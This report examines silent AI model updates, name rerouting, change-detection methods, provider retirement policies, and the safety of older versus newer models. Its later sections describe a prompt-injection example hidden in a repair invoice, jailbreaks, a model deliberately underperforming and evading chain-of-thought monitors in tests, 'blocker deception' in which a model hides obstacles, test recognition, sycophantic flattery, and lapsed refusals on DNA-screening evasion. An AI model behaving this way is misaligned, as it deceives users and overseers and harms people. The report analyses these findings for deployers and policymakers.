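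Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, offer weaker evidence. They ran 25 coding prompts on several Claude models. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed a security-related test the next. They suspect a silent update. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface that does not show exact versions, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the failure.

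### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights without changing its name. ChatGPT users could choose "GPT-4o" from a menu but not a particular release of it. OpenAI kept training the model after its launch in May 2024 and counted five major updates in the first year (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked useful, combined badly. One change added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for answers that score well. The new score weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in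 check, and users' ratings sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

The update passed OpenAI's tests for much the same reason. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but a trial that measures whether users like a model will tend to favour a flattering one. None of the pre-launch checks measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched the update.

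The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the flattering weights for three to five days, depending on when each change reached them. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

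OpenAI now says it will announce even subtle updates, and will block a launch over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. API developers could already choose dated snapshots of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT.

A change under a fixed name can also be an improvement. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. If the company's own measurements are roughly right, a user able to pin the September version would have kept a worse one.

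### Names that lead to a different model

A provider can also leave two models unchanged but send a request for one to the other. Two cases from 2025 caused many complaints. The rerouting did happen in both, although the companies had disclosed more than some of the complaints suggested.

In the spring of 2025, developers were using `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, which had a date in its name, like a snapshot. On 6 May Google released a newer preview, 05-06, and began answering requests for the old name with the new model. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), the launch post on Google's developer blog, said that 03-25 "now points to" the new version and that developers need not do anything. Developers in the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* called the change a silent redirect despite this notice, which was in the post's last paragraph. The switch had already happened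 when the post announced it, so developers had no chance to test the new model first.

Some developers in the thread liked how the new version followed instructions. Others reported slower answers and failures in their own tests. One of them looked for the old model elsewhere by sending identical requests to both dated names, with a fixed random seed and the temperature at zero, and comparing text, token counts and token probabilities. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, the results clearly differed, which suggested that 03-25 still led to the original model there. The same name therefore appears to have referred to different models on two Google services. Google later redirected 05-06 as well, according to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*. All of these were preview models, which Google does not treat as stable.

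Companies that host open models also redirect model names. Together AI's written policy rules out automatic redirects when the new model behaves very differently, costs over 10% more, or has noticeably different safety rules. In those cases, the company gives customers two weeks to switch. Yet it redirects requests for Mistral 7B to a 14-billion-parameter model, twice the size, because it considers them part of the same line. An insurer might not have agreed that the two were similar enough.

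In the ChatGPT case, the model could change from one message to the next. OpenAI announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had chosen. At the end of the month, after strong reactions from GPT-4o users, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that tests had begun. Willison (2025) quotes his explanation that the system switches models for single messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. The Decoder reports that users had identified a variant called `gpt-5-chat-safety` among the models that answered. So although OpenAI had announced the plan, users had to ask during a conversation to find out that the model had changed.

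### How outsiders detect a change

Many APIs return the name of the model that answered, and in May 2025 some developers checked that field to see whether Google had redirected their requests. But the provider fills in the field, and it doesn't show routing faults or new default settings. Outsiders have to measure the answers to find those.

The basic way to detect a change is to send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Answers vary from run to run even when the model hasn't changed, so the comparison requires large sets of them. *You've Changed* (2025) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, to linguistic features of texts collected at different times. This works, but it requires long samples of text, and the cost adds up. One project that ran general benchmarks on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a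 day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reduced the cost of detecting such changes by using token probabilities, which some APIs return with the text.

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this many times. The numbers vary slightly even if nobody has changed anything, because servers process requests in batches and on different machines.
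3. Average each token's figure over an earlier set of answers and a later one, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the model or its serving software has probably changed.

In a test on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a changed model looks more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks with this method would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and would cost $332 a year. Comparing 50-token answers had an AUC of 0.670 and would cost $146 a year.

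The researchers then watched 189 endpoints, each of them one model as sold by one provider, for over four months. Even with a very strict threshold, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm the changes. Of the providers they asked, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned probabilities.

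A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's output text. It uses short prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these prompts sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and then the same token appears every time. Each check sends five such prompts three times each.

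If a model is evenly split between two words on a prompt, three tries will give the same word by chance one time in four, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to check whether a change lasts. On nine altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best text-only alternative cost $67 and reached 0.88. In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, the researchers counted only shifts that lasted at least four days and found eight. One of them matched Together AI's public record of the Mistral redirect.

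This approach may stop working on the largest hosted models, because outsiders can no longer set the temperature to zero on Claude or GPT-6 Astra. Some models also hide their reasoning, which includes the first word they produce.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a way to check whether a provider is selling the model it advertises, based on the fact that models are bad at being random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such requests to 165 models in four languages, at an average cost of $0.21 per model. The resulting profiles could be used to check a model's identity with an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With 240 one-word questions instead of the full set, the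 error rate was 9.5%.

Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that sold the same model. Ten pairs differed by more than the closest 5% of pairs of *different* models. A provider may have compressed the weights to save memory or updated them for good reasons, so this does not prove fraud. An insurer that moves a downloadable model such as Llama from one host to another should still expect some change in behaviour under the same name.

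None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose different sampling limits, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them, and that these differences can look like a swapped model in a simple audit. A deployer that detects a change will usually have to ask the provider what caused it, and may not get an answer.

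### What a pin covers

Pinning a version on the provider's own API seems to keep the weights unchanged. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues saw no change in a dated GPT-4o snapshot between June and December 2025, although their strict threshold could have missed small changes. The evidence for stable behaviour is much weaker on services that host open-weight models.

Even with a pinned version, behaviour can change if the layers around the model change, or if the provider redirects the version name where it has reserved the right to do so. The maker of a finished product built around the model can also update that product separately. Similarly, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 reached computers whose owners had chosen to stay on an older version.

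A deployer can control some of these layers. The insurer can call the API directly, write its own system prompt and set the reasoning effort explicitly. It can also log the date and returned model name with every answer, and send a few fixed prompts each day to detect changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* recommends that researchers keep similar records, because a model name alone does not identify what they measured.

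Pinning a model version doesn't stop the provider from changing the serving software, so pinned deployers also receive repairs. When Anthropic fixed its routing in September 2025, deployers pinned to Sonnet 4 benefited without changing their code.

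## How long can a deployer keep an old model?

An insurer that pinned its claims assistant to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the day of its release, 29 September 2025, could use it on Anthropic's own API for 14 months. Anthropic announced the retirement on 30 September 2026 and switched the model off on 30 November. If the insurer first spent three months testing the model, it had 11 months of use left. To test the successor for three months as well, it had to start before Anthropic announced the retirement.

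### What the providers promise

Most providers publish a notice period, the minimum time between announcing a model's retirement and retiring it. Some also promise a minimum life, counted from release. Amazon Bedrock changed its terms for models launched on or after 7 September 2026, and earlier models remain under the old ones. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives the new terms.

| Provider | Usual notice | Shorter notice | Minimum life |
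|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | None stated |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None stated | About 1 year, marked as tentative |
| Google, Gemini API | Varies: from none to about 15 weeks in 2026 | 11 days for one preview | None stated |
| Microsoft | End date set at launch, email at least 60 days before | 30 days for previews; less for security or compliance problems | 18 months, or 12 for some models |
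| AWS, older models | 6 months | None stated | 12 months |
| AWS, newer models | 6 months for most | 45 days for some | Set model by model |

Anthropic used to promise longer notice before retiring a model. In September 2024 it offered at least six months, except for the little-used Claude 1 models, which got 60 days. At each launch it also gave a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. It kept to six months' notice through June 2025, when it announced the retirement of Claude Opus 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 76 days that August. The 60-day period once limited to Claude 1 now applies to every model, and every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days.

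Anthropic still publishes an earliest retirement date for each model. It has not retired any dated snapshot less than a year after the date in its name, so a deployer can plan around the earliest retirement date and treat the 60-day notice as a last warning. A model can also stay available after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached its earliest retirement date on 15 October 2026 and was still active in early December.

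In the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, the 18 months applies to GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 get only 12.

### How long models have lasted

The next table compares the promises with what happened. If a model's name contains a date, the table uses it as the release date, although the public launch sometimes came days or weeks later. For Gemini, the end date is the day Google starts answering requests with a different model.

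| Model | Released | Ends | Notice given | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 6 months | 40 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Jan 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 6 months | 22 months |
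| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 2 months | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | None | Under 5 months |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 2 weeks | 2 months |

The table exaggerates how quickly model lifetimes are shrinking. It includes a model released in 2025 only if its provider has already decided to retire it, so it leaves out models from the same period that will last longer. Lifetimes have still fallen for OpenAI's main models, since GPT-5 will have run for well under half as long as the GPT-4 snapshot.

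Google can quickly change its promises about how long a model will stay available. On 18 September 2026 it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to past users and wrote that they were "not deprecated" and would stay "until further notice". Google deprecated two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, 45 days later, on 2 November, and stopped serving them on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite remained available.

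The same model can also last for different times on different platforms. Amazon will keep Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock until 8 April 2027, more than four months after Anthropic switched it off. Under Microsoft's June schedule, GPT-5 would run until February 2027, eight weeks longer than at OpenAI, but GPT-4.1 would end in October 2026, three months earlier than at OpenAI. Google's platforms also differed. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why Google's cloud documentation gave the model an October 2026 end date when it had none on the Gemini API.

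An insurer that learns its model is being retired can't always gain time by moving to a platform with a later retirement date. AWS closes a model to new customers once it enters the "Legacy" state that precedes withdrawal. Sonnet 4.5 entered that state on 8 October 2026, eight days after Anthropic announced its retirement. Existing customers may also lose access to a Legacy model after 15 days without a request, which could affect an insurer that runs a model only for quarterly reports.

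How long a customer can keep a model also depends on where its requests run. On 10 October 2026 Amazon gave customers using Claude 3 Haiku in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore 34 days' notice, although its policy for that model is six months. Customers in its main American and European regions had been given the full six months' notice in March.

### Three months where OpenAI had promised six

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the smaller "mini" version of each from its API three months later, on 14 January 2027. All four were generally available models, for which OpenAI had published a six-month minimum notice period by August. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no reason for the shorter notice.

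OpenAI's policy has two exceptions that could justify three months' notice, but neither clearly applies. The company can shorten notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it cited none. It also allows three months for specialised variants, but its examples are versions tuned for chat, coding or long research tasks, unlike these four. OpenAI was still applying its six-month rule two weeks earlier, when it gave GPT-5.1 customers exactly six months. Unless a contract fixes the notice period, a deployer should treat it as a plan the provider can change.

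The short notice causes the most trouble for products that nobody is monitoring. Digital Matters warns that website plugins and chatbots set up in 2024 may still call GPT-4o mini, and that the last weeks before the deadline include Christmas and New Year. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token, but it reasons before answering by default, which can slow answers, raise the total bill and break older plugin code.

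Even a full notice period may not give the insurer that long to test its next model. In August 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5. By mid-November, less than a month before the deadline, it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. An insurer that had promptly tested GPT-5.6 Sol could still switch to it, but it would no longer be the model OpenAI recommended.

Microsoft names a model's official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retiring the model, reasoning that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. Customers who reserve computing capacity in a particular region may get only about 30 days to try the replacement there.

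### What happens on the last day

On Anthropic's API, a request for a retired model returns a 404 error ("not found"). Microsoft returns a 410 error ("gone"). Such requests also fail on Amazon, which does not move customers to another model.

Before that can happen, Microsoft moves customers who have left automatic upgrades on. On 31 March 2026 it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. Until that day, GPT-5.1 was not available as a regional standard deployment in any of the eight regions involved. Customers there could test it only through another type of deployment, such as one that sends requests to machines worldwide. An insurer that has to keep claims data in one region might not have been allowed to test it that way with real claims. Customers with reserved capacity have to migrate themselves.

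Google's rerouting keeps an application running but does not guarantee that the application's requests will still work. According to Releasebot, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model from a lighter product line. Google warned of breaking changes, including the removal of sampling settings and a new way of setting thinking effort. Even moving from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon can raise costs. Both models accept the same requests at the same prices per token, but Carbon may think for longer on complex tasks.

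Intermediaries also set their own terms. Databricks, a data and AI company that resells other makers' models, gives customers 30 or 90 days' notice of a model's retirement. Under its *AI models maintenance policy*, if the model's maker gives less notice, Databricks sends requests to a similar version until its own notice period ends, after which they fail. It does so only if the replacement has the same price and accepts the same requests. When Gemini 3 Pro ended in March 2026, Databricks redirected some customers to Gemini 3.1 Pro until June. This gave them more time to change their code, but their products were already running on a different model, with any regressions it introduced.

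Workato, whose software connects business applications and runs AI agents, switches an agent to the new model 14 days before the old one's deadline, according to its *AI model versions*. Workato's deadline for Sonnet 4.5 was 29 September 2026, so by that rule the switch would have come in mid-September, two weeks before Anthropic announced the model's retirement. GitHub dropped GPT-4.1 from its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2026, according to GitHub's *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026). That was more than seven months before the model's end on OpenAI's API.

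### Fine-tuned models

Some deployers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. An insurer might do this to teach a model how it classifies storm damage. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model on the same day as the model it was built on. The insurer would keep its training examples but would need another model to train with them. OpenAI is also phasing out fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027, eight days before their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 stop working.

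OpenAI was once more lenient. A developer's list in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* shows fine-tuned versions of one GPT-3.5 snapshot running until October 2026, two years after the snapshot itself was withdrawn. Microsoft is still more lenient with OpenAI's models, and plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until October 2027, a year after it withdraws the ordinary model.

### Paying for more time

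Bedrock customers can sometimes pay to delay moving to a newer model. Models launched before September 2026 have a period of "extended access" for at least the last three months before withdrawal, during which the model's maker can raise the price. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog, gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice what Anthropic charged at launch. After the end date, customers can keep using the model only through a private arrangement with its maker. Similarly, some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity from OpenAI. Microsoft does not extend its dates for anyone.

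### Why providers retire models

A hosted model occupies the memory of expensive chips even when few people use it, and those chips can't serve anything else. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the cost of keeping old models public is roughly proportional to their number. Google gave limited capacity as its reason for closing the Gemini 2.5 models to new users.

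OpenAI gave other reasons when it announced a long list of shutdowns in April 2026, citing reliability and simpler model selection in its email to developers. Developers objected in the *Deprecation notice* thread. One said people had spent a great deal of time adapting fine-tuned models to their needs. Another expected to move to Mistral, Chinese or open models before fine-tuning with OpenAI again. Several depended on an older speech model because, they said, its newer snapshot did not follow instructions properly.

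Outsiders can't check how much capacity an old model takes up. But Bedrock's extended access suggests that cost matters more than technical difficulty, since model makers keep supplying old versions to customers who pay more.

### Studies that nobody can repeat

When a provider shuts down a model, researchers can no longer repeat experiments on it. OpenAI has shut down every snapshot that Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested in 2023. It retired both versions of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June version in October 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the disputed prime-number test on the original models.

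Newer studies will become hard to repeat even sooner. By 14 January 2027, neither GPT-4o Mini nor GPT-5 Mini, two of the graders that Yu and colleagues compared in 2026, will be on OpenAI's own API. If another team then gets a different result with a successor, it will not be able to tell whether the first study was wrong or the new model behaves differently. Anyone with the model files can still rerun Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 on the same models.

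Anthropic lists the loss of access for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring a model. Researchers can reduce the damage by saving every prompt and answer, so others can check the analysis later even if they can't collect new data.

### GPT-4o and the people who wanted it back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model for hundreds of millions of people. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they valued the model's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency, and its removal also disrupted people's work. Some had come to treat GPT-4o as a confidant or romantic partner. OpenAI restored it for paying users and promised substantial notice before any future removal.

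Some people at OpenAI saw the protest as evidence against the model. A researcher there who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and argued that users defended it because it flattered them and mirrored their feelings. The model had been especially prone to flattery after the April 2025 update.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave only 15 days' final notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that users had wanted more time to move creative work and had liked the model's warmth, and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more control over personality. It also reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

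The 0.1% figure is small partly because OpenAI's count included people who could not select GPT-4o. Only paying customers still could, so its share among them was probably higher. If the base was at least the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in spring 2025, 0.1% is half a million people or more.

After the deadline, old conversations continued with newer models, and custom versions of ChatGPT built on GPT-4o moved to the nearest equivalent. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom versions until 3 April. Developers can use their API snapshots until January 2027. Chat users generally get less time than developers. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its release, but will keep it on the API until April 2027.

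### Preserving the weights

A provider can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, the insurer can't use a retired model for claims, but preserving the weights means someone might be able to repeat today's experiments later.

Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paid subscribers in its Claude app. Developers can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of the model and found it interesting to study. It has not promised to do the same for other models.

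Part of Anthropic's motive is uncertainty about whether models have interests that matter morally. Before retiring a model, it interviews the model about its preferences, while acknowledging that the setting can bias the answers. Opus 3's answers included an interest in writing outside its conversations with users, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for the model's essays, which staff review but do not edit.

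### Downloaded weights

An insurer can avoid retirement dates by running its own copy of a model, but not by renting an open model from a host. Databricks withdrew Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from pay-per-use service in February 2026, and Microsoft and Amazon scheduled its retirement for June and July. Anyone could still download the model, but at two bytes for each of its 405 billion numbers it takes up about 810 gigabytes, so running it takes several specialised chips. An insurer without them would have needed to find another host. Amazon plans to remove many other open models on 30 March 2027, including versions of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen.

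A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an old open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, can publish a corrected version and urge people to switch, but it cannot change or turn off copies that people have already downloaded. A law requiring upgrades would have to apply to whoever runs those copies.

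## Is an old model less safe than its replacement?

Safety is the strongest reason for making deployers upgrade. People keep finding ways to make a model misbehave after its release, and an old version's weights never change, so those weaknesses remain. Attackers can try every version on sale and use whichever is easiest to exploit. Providers also put most of their new safety work into current models. If all of this is true, an insurer that stays on last year's model is running a product with known weaknesses when a safer one is available.

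Two kinds of attack matter most here. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that defeats a model's safety training and gets it to help with something it should refuse. A *prompt injection* is a hostile instruction hidden in material the model reads. For example, a dishonest claimant might hide a line in a repair invoice telling an insurer's claims assistant to approve the full amount. The insurer would bear that loss, so it already has a reason to want a resistant model. Jailbreaks often harm strangers, whom the insurer has less reason to spend money protecting. At first sight, then, lawmakers have more reason to step in over jailbreaks.

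### What changed from one version to the next

Providers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model, and often compare the model with an earlier one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and in a system card, which Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarizes with comments. Anthropic published the Claude results when it launched Fable 5.

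| Models compared | What the tests measured | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Resistance to jailbreaks | Better |
| | Resistance to prompt injection | Better |
| | Serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half as many flags |
| | How easily monitors can catch misbehaviour | Worse |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Most tests of whether it acts as intended | About the same |
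| | Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| | Failure to mention obstacles, in two tests | More frequent |
| | Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| | Signs of recognising a test | More |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Resistance to harmful requests about cyberattacks | Better |
| | Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | About the same |

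GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to jailbreaks supports the case for upgrading. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks that people had found in earlier testing periods, then attacked it with new automated tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's weights can't benefit from that work. But OpenAI's overview gives no success rates, so a deployer can't tell whether one attack in ten still succeeds or one in ten thousand. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

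The same upgrade made misbehaviour harder to catch. OpenAI's monitors read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. GPT-6 Astra has more control over that text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past them on sabotage tasks. The tests don't show that it would do so unprompted.

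GPT-6.2 Astra's failure to mention obstacles could hurt an insurer more than the table suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the fault "blocker deception". If the claims assistant can't open a photograph of the garage, for example, a model with this fault may write a summary that looks complete and doesn't mention the problem. An improper action, such as changing a record without permission, at least leaves a trace in the file, but a claims handler has no reason to check a summary that looks complete.

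When a model shows signs of recognising tests, all the other rows are harder to interpret, because the model may behave better when it suspects a test than in ordinary use. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports, expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that a newer model with equal scores is probably less safe than the one it replaces. The scores alone can't establish that, but if he is right, comparisons between versions will tend to overstate how safe the newer one is.

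### A refusal that disappeared

An outside test found that GPT-6.2 Astra had, for a time, lost a safeguard that GPT-6 Astra had. SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks, got early access to the model on 26 October 2026. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one SecureBio benchmark tests whether an AI agent will help someone get past that screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), with OpenAI's biology filters off, earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, refused all of these requests, while the early GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

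In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping. SecureBio points out that the same help could still work with the dangerous sequence.

SecureBio reported its findings to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. With the filters off, the updated model refused every request. All the versions SecureBio tested shared one underlying checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), so OpenAI apparently restored the refusals without training a new model from scratch. The versions with full production filters blocked every request throughout.

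The filters therefore hid the regression. Anyone comparing the two models as ordinary customers receive them would have seen a 100% refusal rate for both. SecureBio found the difference only because OpenAI let it turn off the filters, which a deployer can't do.

The new model was not more dangerous in every respect. Without any biology safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the screening-evasion benchmark, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. It scored about three points higher on a virology test and lower on two other biology tests.

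### Would attackers go back to an older version?

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's older models had weaker protection. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could start again whenever the model blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, had no filters to block cyberattack requests, so an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could try the same request there.

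The attacker would also get a less capable assistant. Anthropic describes most tasks in that test as simple, and some only involved encrypting files on a remote server. An old model may be good enough for that. An attacker who wants to find an unknown flaw in well-defended software needs a stronger model, so the older one's weaker filters may help little. Neither Anthropic's launch post nor OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra reports how many attackers went back to an older version, so this part of the case for upgrades rests on attackers' incentives.

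When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8 instead of refusing outright. This is safe enough because Opus 4.8's answer can do less harm.

This also helps explain why new models get the strongest protection. OpenAI adapted the safeguards for each GPT-5.6 model to what that model could do, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). An old model may have weaker filters because its maker has neglected it or because it needs less guarding, and a deployer usually can't tell which.

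Stronger safeguards also have drawbacks. OpenAI monitors all tool use by outside customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra, which takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to detect new attacks, including traffic on other companies' platforms. It promises not to train on the data and to log any human access. An insurer that had promised customers not to store their claims with outside companies would have to change that promise before upgrading to Fable 5.

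Even if attackers do prefer old versions, making the insurer upgrade would barely hinder them. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't need the insurer's claims assistant, since they can open an account and call the old model directly. Only the provider can close that route, by retiring the model, putting better filters in front of it or refusing new customers, as Amazon does with Legacy models. Attackers who can download a capable open-weight model have another route, which retirement dates don't affect.

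Prompt injection is different because the attacker can't choose the model. The dishonest claimant has to deal with whichever version the insurer runs, so insurers on weaker versions are easier targets. If the newer model resists injection better, as GPT-6 Astra did, upgrading directly protects the insurer and its customers. The deployer already bears the losses from its own mistakes, which gives it a reason to upgrade, so a legal duty is least needed where upgrading helps most. That reasoning fails when the loss falls on customers, for example if a hidden instruction makes the assistant reveal someone else's claim.

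### A safer model can still do more damage

Expected harm depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage each success does. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on each of two models. Against the old model, 20 attempts succeed, and each does one unit of damage. Against the new model, only five succeed, but each does ten units. Attacks succeed a quarter as often on the new model, yet total damage rises from 20 units to 50.

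These numbers are invented, but the damage a model could do has risen quickly. OpenAI rates dangerous abilities on its own scale, where "Critical" is above "High". In July 2026 it rated the GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, which means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

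The insurer's own exposure depends more on what it lets the assistant do. An injected instruction can produce a bad draft if the assistant can only draft replies, but it can cost money if the assistant can also send payments. The insurer gains nothing from a model that can break into well-protected systems, and a less capable one may serve it just as well.

### Fixing a flaw without new weights

Some safety flaws can be fixed by changing the safeguards around a model, without replacing the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, for example, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's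 more permissive safeguards as the only difference.

The first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worked the same way, and Anthropic explained how Fable's safeguards handled a request:

1. Classifiers look for signs of misuse, including attempts at a jailbreak.
2. If they find any in a covered subject, they stop Fable 5 from answering.
3. Opus 4.8 answers in its place, and the user is told about the switch.

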